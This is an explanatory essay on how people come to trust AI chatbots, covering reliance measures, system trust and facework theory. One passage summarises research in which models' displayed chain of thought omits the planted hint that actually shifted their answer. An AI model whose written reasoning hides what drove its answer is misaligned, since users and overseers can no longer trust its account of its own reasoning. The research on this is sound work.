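# How Users Form Trust in AI Models Through Institutional and Interface Cues

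## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust in AI models is people's willingness to depend on the output of systems whose workings they cannot inspect. Researchers in sociology, psychology and human-computer interaction study how this trust arises. Much of their work concerns cues, which are pieces of information, such as a company's logo, a citation, a warning or a confident tone, that a user can take as a sign that a system deserves trust. Whether a cue changes how much people trust a system is a separate question from whether it helps them follow the system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

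A man who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure might hurt his back and turn to a chatbot on a Sunday evening. He names the tablet and asks whether he can take ibuprofen with it. Within seconds, he has three clear paragraphs with a recommendation and a reason for it.

He can check some of this by reading the leaflets in both boxes, opening any link in the reply, rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changes, or waiting until Monday to ring a pharmacist. All of that takes time, and the more of it he does, the less he needs the chatbot. He cannot find out which texts shaped the answer, how often the system gets questions like his right, or what tests the provider (the company that makes the model) ran before releasing it. If he is typing into a pharmacy chain's own help window, he may not know whose model is behind it. The literature calls the pharmacy a deployer, an organisation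 that offers a model to users under its own name.

Professionals are not much better placed. In September 2025, hospital doctors in Bursa, Türkiye, gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and compared its warnings with those of UpToDate, a curated interaction checker. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, report that they could not verify whether the model behind the product stayed the same during their two-week study. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 serious alerts, and nearly half of them (349) concerned pairs of drugs for which the checker listed no interaction. It also missed 25 interactions that the checker rated as major. The checker is not a gold standard, the model is now more than a year old, and an intensive-care patient on eight drugs differs greatly from a man with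 a bad back, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how reliable an answer to his question would be. But a user with only the chatbot's text could not have told which alerts had a counterpart in the checker.

### Where the answer comes from

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) describe the procedure in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. During training, the program picks up patterns from an enormous body of writing, for instance that "paper" appears near "pen" more often than near "shoe", and keeps a mathematical summary of those texts. To answer a question, the model uses the summary to compute a likely continuation, with a little random variation, so the same question can produce different answers. It does not look up the answer in a particular document,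 so the user has no document to trace the answer back to.

AI models produce true and false statements by the same procedure. A hallucination is a plausible statement from a model that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* describes a test of AI-written hospital discharge summaries in which 6% contained invented information and 3% added medicines that nobody had prescribed. Those figures come from an older generation of models, but such errors are still hard for readers to spot, because an invented prescription looks just like a real one on the page.

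Many chatbots can now search the web and attach links, which at least gives users sources to open. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that these links can be inaccurate or fail to support the sentence they follow. They also note that the explanation in a chatbot's reply gives reasons why the answer is correct, but doesn't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

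The reasoning that some chatbots display before they answer, called the chain of thought, does not always show the user how the model reached its answer. To do so, it would have to carry the relevant information from the question to the answer, a condition that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out formally. Researchers test this by planting a misleading hint in a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists several experiments, including those by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which the model's answer shifts to match the hint but the written reasoning never mentions it. Users can supply such hints themselves by asking leading questions, such as "ibuprofen is fine with this, isn't it?" The same paper also cites newer evidence that models can continue producing reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

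Displayed reasoning can still be informative. The same research suggests that it tends to reflect the actual computation when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. The model may well not need them for a question about two common medicines. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) offers one way to check, which is to replace a step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant. Someone using a chatbot on a phone can't run that test, so for them the reasoning is one more cue about whether to trust the answer.

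### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose. It also requires more than predictability, since employees who can predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news will be unwilling to bring it.

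Mayer and colleagues assumed that the trusted party acts by its own will, which fits a colleague better than a program. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. With AI, reliance means acting on an output, whatever one thinks of the system that produced it. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own judgement can each keep people from relying on a system they trust, or lead them to rely on one they distrust.

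Trustworthiness, the third term, refers to the actual qualities of a system that would justify trust, as opposed to how trustworthy the system seems. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, criticize work on AI for focusing on these qualities and neglecting how people judge them, although two people can judge the same system quite differently.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. The man with the bad back may rely on a chatbot he doesn't trust, because the pharmacy is shut and he is in pain. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser whom a client distrusts but whose proposal is still the best option. Or the man may trust the chatbot in general but not take the ibuprofen it recommends, because the leaflet contradicts the advice. A well-maintained interaction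 checker is trustworthy, but he neither trusts nor relies on it if he has never heard of it and closes it at once. In an accident that Lee and See describe, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted and relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned. They did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Attitude and behaviour differ, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with stated willingness accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People also accept advice from systems they have reservations about, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong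 Reasons* (2026).

### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced earlier lists of what makes one party seem more trustworthy than another, some with as many as ten factors, to three factors. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, aside from a selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

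Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who might mentor a junior employee. The manager may know the company thoroughly and have a spotless record of fair dealing, but the employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake if the manager has no particular attachment to them. A kind but incompetent mentor, meanwhile, could do real damage to the employee's career. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, since third parties can vouch for it, and that benevolence matters more as the relationship develops. Before any information is available, trust depends on the person's own propensity to trust, which varies with personality, experience and culture.

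For machines, Lee and See use a parallel set that Lee and Moray had proposed in 1992:

- Performance (ability) is what the automation does, and how reliably.
- Process (integrity) is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose (benevolence) is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent.

The last point, benevolence, fits a program least well. A program has no good or ill will toward anyone, so the question becomes whether the company is benevolent and what it built the product for.

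By this scheme, the man with the Sunday-evening question has little to go on. His evidence of the chatbot's performance may come from recipes and letters of complaint. Mayer and colleagues insist that ability is specific to a domain, so a good letter is little evidence of how well the chatbot handles drug interactions. He cannot see the chatbot's process, and its purpose is general use rather than checking medicines, though nothing stops him from using it for that. Lee and See add that trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. When direct evidence is this thin, people can fall back on system trust. They trust that an institution and its safeguards work, much as they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title.

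### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Trust can be too high as well as too low. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's real capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Someone with poor resolution can have roughly the right level of trust in a chatbot overall and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

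The corresponding terms for behaviour matter most for judging a cue. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones.

The obvious way to measure this is to count how often people end up with the right answer when the AI was right, and how often when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that such a count mixes two different things. If the user already had the right answer and the AI agreed, nobody learns anything about the user's judgement. So they have participants answer first on their own, then see the AI's advice, then answer again, and they keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree about what is right. That yields two rates:

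- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user stays with the right answer.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Underreliance is one minus the first rate, and overreliance is one minus the second. This sense of overreliance is narrower than usual because it covers only cases where the user was right to begin with.

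In an invented example, a user and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Where they agree, the user keeps their first answer. Where they disagree, the user switches to the AI's answer at a rate of 0.8 when the AI is right, and keeps their own at a rate of 0.4 when it is wrong. The company then adds a cue, such as a reassuring badge, that raises trust in all of the AI's answers. The user now follows the AI more often whether or not it is right, so the first rate rises to 0.9 and the second falls to 0.2.

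| | Questions | Right in the end, before the cue | Right in the end, after the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 79 |

Alone, the user would have got 60 answers right and the AI 80. The badge raises their joint score from 78 to 79, which a company that measured only accuracy would call a success. But when the user is right and the AI is wrong, the user now switches to the wrong answer in eight cases out of ten, up from six. The user has learned nothing from the badge about which answers to believe. Accuracy rises because, when the two disagree, this AI is right far more often than this user.

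If that changes, the same cue does harm. Its gain is 0.1 times the number of questions that only the AI gets right, and its loss is 0.2 times the number that only the user gets right. Gain and loss are equal when the AI alone is right on twice as many questions as the user alone. In the next table, the AI and the user are again both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 10, and only the split of the other 40 changes.

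| Only AI right / only user right | User alone | AI alone | Before the cue | After the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 10 | 60 | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| 20 / 20 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| 10 / 30 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

In the last row, the user would have done best without the chatbot. An expert using a general-purpose model in a specialised field may be in this position, as may anyone asking about a part of a subject where the model is weak, and neither is likely to know it.

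Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling reliance appropriate: the user with advice must beat both the user alone and the AI alone. In the first row neither 78 nor 79 passes, since blind acceptance of every answer would have scored 80. Is blind acceptance then the right policy? If the AI's errors are random and nobody can spot them, yes, and Schemmer and colleagues say so: one should simply follow whichever party is better on average. The case for judging answer by answer depends on errors that a person has some chance of recognising. A cue that helped with that might move the rates to 0.9 and 0.6, and the score in the first row would then be 83, better than either party alone. (They also give a short formula for this standard, but it compares the joint result only with the AI. The last row satisfies the formula and still falls short of the user alone.)

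Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. In the first row, the cue prevents three errors of underreliance and causes two of overreliance, so it does net harm if an error of overreliance is more than one and a half times as harmful as one of underreliance. With medicines, the harm depends on more than which of the two types an error is. Accepting a false reassurance and rejecting a correct warning both lead the man to take tablets he should not combine, whereas accepting a false alarm leaves him with a sore back.

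In experiments, people who accepted more of an AI's right answers also tended to resist fewer of its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews selected for the study. Participants who reported more trust in the AI switched to its right answers more often and resisted its wrong ones less often. The effects were small, and participants rated their trust only after finishing the reviews, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task went. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off with explanations that included examples. People who saw them switched to a right AI more often than people who saw explanations based on features, and resisted a wrong one less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates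 are imprecise, with intervals that run from almost zero to a quarter or a third.

A score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people visibly judging advice any better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (37.7% against 40.0%), and the researchers found no sign that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

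Researchers have not agreed on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Ten reported the switching rate, nine the resisting rate, and sixteen plain accuracy, which could not have detected the badge's effect on overreliance. Raees and Papangelis also warn that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

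The two rates also have a weakness, because they require people to answer before they see the advice. Schemmer and colleagues concede that committing to a first answer may make people more resistant to advice. Outside the laboratory, few people write down their own view before they consult a chatbot, and the man with the bad back asked because he had no view to write down.

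## How people trust institutions they cannot inspect

The man with the bad back cannot inspect his blood-pressure tablets either. He has never seen the factory, cannot test the dose, and could not name anyone who made them. He still takes one every morning, with water he has not tested, and keeps his savings in a bank whose accounts he has never read. Sociologists were asking how people come to depend on such things long before chatbots existed, and the idea of system trust comes from their answers.

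### Trust and confidence

In *Trust and Power* (2017), whose part on trust first came out in German in 1968, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann starts from the problem that the future holds far more possibilities than will ever happen. A person who tried to allow for all of them would never act. Before an operation, for example, the surgeon might be drunk, the anaesthetic might be mislabelled, or the power might fail. Luhmann writes that people cannot endure facing the world's complexity at its most extreme. Trust lets them "prune the future" to a size they can handle now, so the patient goes ahead as if the label were right, without knowing that it is.

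People who know each other well can base their trust on acquaintance, but a bank's customer cannot get to know everyone who handles her money. Luhmann proposed that she can rely instead on system trust, the belief that controls are built into the system. Auditors check the books, a supervisor checks the bank, and courts punish fraud. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021), which applies this theory to AI, quotes a definition that gives special weight to the legal system. Instead of judging whether a particular banker is honest, the customer can judge whether somebody would catch a dishonest one, which she can do without meeting any bankers. She can't inspect the auditors or the supervisor either, so her trust in the controls rests on much the same kind of evidence as her trust in the bank.

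Twenty years later, Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988) separated trust from confidence. Someone who leaves home in the morning without a weapon is confident, because the possibility of an attack doesn't occur to them. Trust involves a risk that people recognize and could have declined, as when they buy a used car or leave a babysitter alone in their flat. For Luhmann, the possible damage must also be greater than the hoped-for benefit, or the decision is ordinary calculation. Confidence and trust differ, too, in whom people blame when things go badly. A pedestrian hit by a car that leaves the road blames the driver, while the buyer of a bad car partly blames himself.

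The same act can take trust or confidence, depending on whether the person sees it as a risky choice or as something they have to do. A visit to the doctor may feel like either. Nobody in a modern economy decides each day whether to accept money, so using it takes confidence, but choosing one investment over another takes trust. Elections may turn confidence in politics into trust, but trust can turn back into confidence if people come to think that their votes change nothing.

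People who lose confidence in a system they cannot leave feel alienated and complain, which may have no immediate effect on the system. People who lose trust, by contrast, stop doing things such as seeking early treatment or investing. Luhmann's example is wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of into industry. He thought the two losses could also reinforce each other, since an economy without investment gives people less reason for confidence in it.

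By 1988, Luhmann held that taking part in large systems such as the economy or politics requires "confidence, but not trust", because nobody chooses whether to take part. Much of what other writers call system trust is therefore confidence in his later vocabulary. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) also distinguishes trust from confidence, but by predictability. It reserves "trust" for cases where we cannot predict people's behaviour and so cannot have confidence in them, either because no system of sanctions applies to them or because we share no sense of familiarity with them. On this view, choosing an architect takes only confidence, and "system trust" is close to a contradiction, because working sanctions make trust unnecessary. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, Frederiksen tested Luhmann's link between trust and risk and concluded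 that they are two ways of perceiving and managing uncertainty, not two parts of one decision.

Some of this disagreement is about terminology, but the distinction is useful to anyone who measures trust. A customer who has never thought of moving her money and one who has compared five banks may both tick "I trust my bank" on a questionnaire, but they may behave quite differently after bad news about their bank.

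### Abstract systems and access points

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) argues that Luhmann was wrong to tie trust to conscious choice. He treats trust as a particular type of confidence, and usually a continuous state. He goes upstairs in his own house without fear, for example, although he knows the structure could in principle collapse and understands very little of what the architect and builder knew. Then he drives to the airport, on roads and past traffic lights that other specialists designed, and boards a plane he understands even less. His faith is more in the expertise the architect applied than in the architect.

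Giddens uses the term expert systems for bodies of technical and professional knowledge (not the computer programs of the same name). He groups them with money, which strangers can exchange without knowing anything about each other, and calls both abstract systems. Both disembed social relations, lifting them out of a local setting and stretching them across time and distance. Someone who once depended on a local moneylender she had known for years now depends on a payment network run by people in other countries.

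Giddens defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system for a given set of outcomes. Trust in a person expresses faith in their honour or love, while trust in a system expresses faith in the correctness of technical principles. Trust in a system therefore does not depend on anyone's good intentions, which seems right for a staircase but less so for a bank. A bank can do its sums perfectly and still sell its customers products that harm them. Giddens partly allows for this, since he grants that trust in persons always has some bearing on whether people expect a system to work properly.

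People have faith in principles they don't know partly because, in their experience, the systems generally work. Regulators add to this faith by licensing machines and monitoring the standards of aircraft manufacturers. Giddens gives most weight to school, where children learn science as a set of first principles that are more or less beyond doubt and come to respect technical knowledge of all kinds. Only those who study science for longer find out how much of it is contested. This respect is mixed with suspicion, as the stock figure of the mad scientist shows.

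Giddens calls dependence on an abstract system a faceless commitment. Facework commitments are ties of trust that people maintain in each other's presence. The two meet at access points, where lay people encounter a system's representatives, for instance in a surgery, a courtroom or a plane. A patient may get to know a dentist over many years, but most such meetings are short, so trust depends a good deal on the representative's demeanour. Judges are grave, doctors are solemn, and cabin crew are cheerful in a way that people recognise as part of the job.

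Everyone knows that a judge's gravity does not make the law reliable. Demeanour still matters, on Giddens's account, because access points, where people meet a system's representatives, remind them that fallible human beings operate it. Airline passengers want reassurance that the crew are reliable and that the knowledge behind them is sound. Giddens suggests that the crew's calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of announcements about how safe flying is. This is a conjecture without measurements, but he gives a reason why it might be true. When an abstract system fails someone, the only answer available is statistical, and an accident rate cannot give a frightened passenger the personal reassurance of a steward sitting beside her.

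Professionals also control what the public sees. Giddens borrows the distinction between frontstage and backstage from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Surgeons work out of sight partly because they need to concentrate, but they also have an interest in playing down the gap between medical knowledge, which patients respect, and the fallible people who apply it and sometimes depend on luck. Giddens writes that patients who knew about every error on the wards would be unlikely to trust the staff so completely.

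If an airline's crew have learnt to be calm on every flight, they will be calm on a badly maintained plane too, so a passenger can't tell from their manner whether her plane is well maintained. If she trusts the airline because the crew seem calm, her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, because it doesn't change with the condition of the plane.

### Facework in Goffman, Giddens and Kroeger

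Goffman introduced the term "face-work" in a 1955 essay, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967). He defines face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims" through how they act in an encounter and what others take that to mean. Face-work is whatever people do to keep their actions consistent with that image. When someone's stomach rumbles in a meeting, for example, everyone politely carries on as if nothing had happened. If the slip is too big to ignore, a small ritual follows in which someone points it out, the offender apologises or makes a joke of it, the others accept, and the offender thanks them.

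The exchanges Goffman describes affect the standing of the people in the room, whereas Giddens is concerned with the standing of a system that is mostly somewhere else. The two can conflict. A young doctor who is unsure of a dose and looks it up in front of the patient may lose a little face, in Goffman's sense, by showing that she doesn't know it by heart, but the patient may think better of the hospital for having a reference book and doctors who use it. But Goffman had noticed that people can represent more than themselves. He mentions the person who makes a good showing for a profession or a religion, and the representative of a nation who gambles with a face to which many other people's feelings are attached.

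*Facework* (Kroeger, 2017) found that later writers often confused the two ideas, and it proposed a formal definition, which Knowles and Richards quote. Facework is "the translation of interpersonal trust into trust which pertains to an institutional system". The system's representatives do this through their conduct. They use their own agency, and others see them drawing on the system's rules and resources to signal trustworthiness.

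For example, a nurse about to start a blood transfusion reads the patient's name and date of birth from the wristband, calls a colleague over to check the bag against it, and apologises for asking the same question a third time. The wristband, the second check and the colleague's time come from the hospital's rules and resources, but the apology is the nurse's own. The patient, who already liked her, concludes that this is a careful hospital. The trust has moved from the nurse to the hospital, including night-shift staff the patient will never meet.

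The check counts as facework only if the patient sees it. If the two nurses did it in a back room, the patient would be just as safe, but there would be no facework. Nurses who went through the motions at the bedside without reading the label would still be doing facework, even though the check would not protect the patient. Kroeger's definition describes how trust arises and does not require the system to be trustworthy. One has to find out separately whether the trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the trustworthiness did.

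*Trusting Organizations* (Kroeger, 2012) argues that trust passes from a person to an organisation when outsiders regard the representative's conduct as typical and as the product of the organisation's own roles and routines. Kroeger compares the prescribed part of the job to the compulsory figures in ice skating and the improvised part to the free skate. Outsiders often can't tell which part they are watching, so a hospital may get the credit for a kindness that was the nurse's own idea. Trust also passes from the organisation to the person, so people who already trust the hospital will find it easier to trust a nurse they have just met.

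### The white coat, the code and the register

The rules and resources in Kroeger's definition come from Giddens's theory of social structure, which divides them into three dimensions that Knowles and Richards describe as signification, legitimation and domination. There are familiar examples of each in medicine.

Signification covers the symbols that people can interpret because they know the institution. In a hospital, a white coat means "doctor" to someone who knows that doctors wear white coats there, but the same coat means something else in a butcher's shop.

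Legitimation covers norms and values. Doctors, for example, have a code of conduct that includes keeping patients' secrets and obtaining consent. Patients rarely read it, but they have a rough idea of what it contains, and the profession upholds it by punishing doctors who break it.

Domination covers ordinary kinds of power, both over things, such as the drugs cupboard, and over people, such as a consultant's authority over junior staff. It also includes the regulator's power to strike a doctor off the register, after which the doctor can no longer legally practise. The register is therefore a check on doctors, and Knowles and Richards note that trust is stronger when the system checks the powerful than when everything depends on their benevolence.

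Trust depends partly on whether the coat, the code and the register support each other. If the regulator never struck anyone off, doctors could ignore the code without consequences, and patients who noticed would stop believing in it. The coat would still identify doctors, but it would no longer give patients much reason to confide in them. If anybody could put on a coat and walk the wards, patients could not tell whether the code and the register applied to the person at the bedside, even if both were in perfect order. Patients normally see only the coat, which is the easiest of the three to copy, and it justifies only as much trust as the code and the register behind it.

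### Where representative and institution differ

The person at the access point may not be a fair sample of the institution, as when a charming adviser works at a badly run bank. By Kroeger's reasoning, customers will extend their trust in her to the bank if they think she is typical of it, and Kroeger says a skilled representative often needs to encourage that belief by showing commitment to the organisation. Facework therefore explains trust in a bad bank just as well as trust in a good one. To tell a bad bank from a good one, customers would need another source of information, such as published accounts or the regulator's record of penalties, and most look at neither.

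Kroeger argues that an unsuitable representative can damage trust in an institution even when outsiders regard that person as an exception, because they may wonder why the institution gave them an important job. For example, a rude receptionist at an excellent clinic could hurt the clinic's reputation even among patients who think the other staff are polite. If Kroeger is right, a good representative helps an institution only if people think she is typical of it, while a poor one can hurt it either way.

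A bad experience with one organisation may not do much damage to trust in the wider system. Kroeger distinguishes trust in an organisation from trust in a whole system such as medicine or banking. People can name an organisation, test it over several visits and compare it with others. System trust is more diffuse, and people mostly take it for granted. A patient offended at one clinic is therefore more likely to change clinics than to give up on medicine. Giddens describes similar reactions to bad experiences at access points, where people deal with a system's representatives. Someone whose heating engineers keep failing may learn to fix the boiler herself. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may move the rest into a savings account, but would find it much harder to give up money altogether.

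Good experiences can also stay local, so years of pleasant dealings with one doctor need not improve a patient's opinion of the health service. Luhmann observed that people often have a low opinion of bureaucracy or big companies but are quite happy with their own bank and doctor. He thought this kind of trust might still protect a system when confidence in it declines.

Theories built on facework have the most difficulty explaining trust in systems with no human representative. People turn on taps and lights without meeting anyone from the utility company. Giddens thinks trust in abstract systems usually involves meeting the people responsible, but he accepts that sometimes it doesn't. Kroeger makes a stronger claim about the need for representatives, saying that organisations without them would be incapable of the interaction that trust building requires.

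Repeated use can give people some grounds for trust. If tap water has come out every day for years, that is decent evidence that it will come out tomorrow. It is much weaker evidence that the water contains no lead, because people can't taste lead at the levels found in tap water and the harm takes years to appear. For anything they can't notice, users have to rely on inspectors, news reports and the general respect for expertise that they learnt at school. Knowles and Richards think the public is in much the same position with AI.

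### Trust or resignation

One objection to this account is that people may rely on institutions because they have no alternative, not because they trust them. Giddens himself supplies most of the material for this objection. He writes that people in earlier societies could ignore priests and sorcerers and get on with their lives, but nobody today can opt out of expert knowledge altogether. He even describes trust in abstract systems as largely a "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed". Someone who drinks tap water because there is no other water has not shown that she trusts it. Luhmann is blunter about large systems, saying that people have no occasion to decide whether to have confidence in them and can only feel unhappy and complain.

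Researchers use the term "as if trust" for acting as though one trusted something when one does not. Knowles and Richards point out that this behaviour is a puzzle for theories in which beliefs lead to decisions and decisions to actions. If people act the same way with or without trust, it is unclear why their beliefs matter.

Giddens replies that it would be "quite mistaken" to see only passive dependence here. People strike what he calls a bargain with modernity, mixing deference and scepticism, comfort and fear in different proportions. Some people who object to fluoride buy bottled water and a few move to another area, but hardly anyone refuses piped water completely. People who generally accept a system can still have different attitudes towards it, and some of those attitudes show in their behaviour. He also thinks that how easily people use these systems reflects how well they work.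 This second point is weaker, because people can get used to a system that serves them badly if they have never known a better one.

Another reply, based on Luhmann's distinction, is that confidence matters even when people cannot opt out, because those who lack it become alienated and may retreat into smaller, more local worlds. They still use money and go to court, so a researcher who counted only transactions would miss the change.

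The objection does refute the common inference that people who use a system must trust it, since use shows only reliance. But they may still trust it, and evidence of that trust has to come from situations where they have some choice. Almost everyone needs a bank account, so having one is very weak evidence of trust in the bank. Keeping all one's savings in a single bank is somewhat stronger evidence if it would be easy to split them between two.

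## Access points and facework in AI

People at least know that they have a bank account. They often deal with AI without knowing it, for instance when a program sorts their job application or flags their card payment as suspicious. Knowles and Richards start from this difference. The general public, they write, "are not users of AI; they are subject to AI". They published their argument in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It has four steps:

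1. Members of the public cannot judge whether individual AI systems deserve trust.
2. When people cannot judge individual systems, their trust attaches to the wider institution and its power to punish.
3. That trust grows when the institution's representatives visibly uphold its rules.
4. Public trust in AI therefore needs a regulatory system that works and that people can see working.

Knowles and Richards support the claim about individual systems by asking whether an ordinary person could follow Toreini and colleagues' model of trust in AI, which builds on ability, benevolence and integrity. In the model, a person forms a belief about a system, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Forming a sound belief takes expertise and continual monitoring, and nobody can monitor every system that affects them. Accepting a risk requires knowing what it is, and acting on a decision requires being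 able to refuse, which a job applicant usually can't do.

The institution in the second step is the whole system that sets rules for AI companies and enforces them, not OpenAI or any other single company. Knowles and Richards call this system "AI-as-an-institution". In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines, which people rarely worry about because they believe that somebody punishes breaches of safety rules. On this view, the public distrusts AI because people have noticed that it lacks such a system, and their failure to understand the technology matters little.

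But Knowles and Richards describe other sources of distrust, including films about machines that escape human control, marketing that presents AI as magic, and scandals such as Cambridge Analytica. Good regulation would not remove the films. The argument also does not rule out that people could come to trust AI through repeated use, as they do tap water. It is more convincing as an account of what would justify public trust than of what causes it.

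### Positive and negative facework

The representatives in the third step include legislators, regulators, and AI companies and their staff. Knowles and Richards give examples of conduct they expect to build trust (positive facework) or erode it (negative facework), and sort them by the three dimensions of structure that the white coat, the code and the register illustrated.

| | Positive facework | Negative facework |
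|---|---|---|
| Domination (power and control) | Stressing human control over AI; pointing to documentation and outside audits of it | Grand promises about future AI; explaining a model's workings to the public |
| Legitimation (norms and values) | Celebrating good AI and the removal of bad AI; displaying a certificate and describing how rigorous the process was | Hiding untrustworthy AI; many companies certifying themselves |
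| Signification (shared meanings) | Saying what "trustworthy AI" means and relating it to public concerns | Giving purely technical reasons for trust; dwelling on inconsistent interpretations of fairness |

Knowles and Richards argue that explaining a model's workings to the public may imply that people need to understand it to protect themselves. Similarly, if a pharmacist showed a patient the chemistry of a tablet and asked whether it looked safe, the patient might wonder whether the medicines regulator was doing its job. The argument is surprising because a large field of research tries to make AI more trusted by making it easier to understand.

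They do want experts to have explanations. They mainly propose documentation that outside auditors could use to judge a system, and a body of precedents similar to case law. They also want the public to be able to challenge AI, and think lawsuits would help establish norms.

The paper has no participants and no measure of trust, so the entries in the table are untested predictions. The prediction about explanations could easily be wrong, because a user might take an explanation as a sign that the company has nothing to hide. In the table, a certificate from a rigorous auditor counts as positive facework and a company's own certificate as negative, but a user who sees only the badge may not know which kind it is. The experiments on certification discussed later can help settle how people respond.

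### People who choose their chatbot

The claim that the public cannot judge individual systems applies less well to chatbots. Chatbot users know they are using AI. They have usually chosen the product, can read its answers, and can put the same question to a competitor. Someone who asks how to get red wine out of a shirt will know within the hour whether the advice worked. For tasks like this, users get the feedback that Knowles and Richards thought the public lacked.

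Users can also leave, and a subscriber who cancels costs the company money. Knowles and Richards, in contrast, expected public distrust to have no effect through the market, because they thought people could not reject AI that was built into everything else.

The claim applies much better to the man asking about ibuprofen. If the advice is bad, the harm may take weeks to appear, and he may never connect it with the chatbot. And if he asks in the pharmacy's help window, the pharmacy has chosen the model for him.

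A person can choose one AI system and be subject to another on the same day, as when an applicant uses a chatbot to polish a job application and an employer's program then rejects it. In Luhmann's terms, using the chatbot requires trust, and the applicant may blame himself if it turns out to be a bad choice. He didn't choose the employer's program, so if it disappoints him, he loses confidence rather than trust.

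### The chatbot as an access point

Most users encounter an AI company only through its chatbot, so the chatbot looks like an access point in Giddens's sense. Its replies include apologies for mistakes, reasons for refusing a request, and answers to questions about the company's policies. In a bank, a clerk would do all of this. Kroeger thought that organisations without human representatives could not have the kind of interaction that builds trust, but users can interact with a chatbot at length with no human present.

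A chatbot is both the access point and the product. An airline passenger can weigh a steward's calm manner against a rattling wing. With a chatbot, the same model produces both the manner and the advice, so a user who finds the manner reassuring has no second source to compare it with.

The steward's calm is at least weak evidence that the plane is safe, because she is on board too and would have good reason to look worried if she knew something was wrong. A doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose the right to practise, but a chatbot has no licence or career to lose. Its maker can retrain or withdraw it, and a court can make a company pay damages, but the consequences fall on people the user has never met.

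Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot is dealing with the same program, whereas a charming bank adviser may be quite unlike her colleagues. A long conversation with a chatbot is therefore decent evidence about the product, and better evidence than a meeting with one adviser is about the bank's staff, at least for the kinds of question that came up. It is not evidence of how the company tests its models or what it does with the conversation afterwards.

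A chatbot is an access point in that people meet the system there. It fits Kroeger's definition of facework poorly, because the definition requires representatives who use their own agency and answer to the system's rules. Users may still treat a chatbot as a representative, and one airline argued in a legal dispute that its chatbot was close to being one.

### Who answered for Air Canada's chatbot

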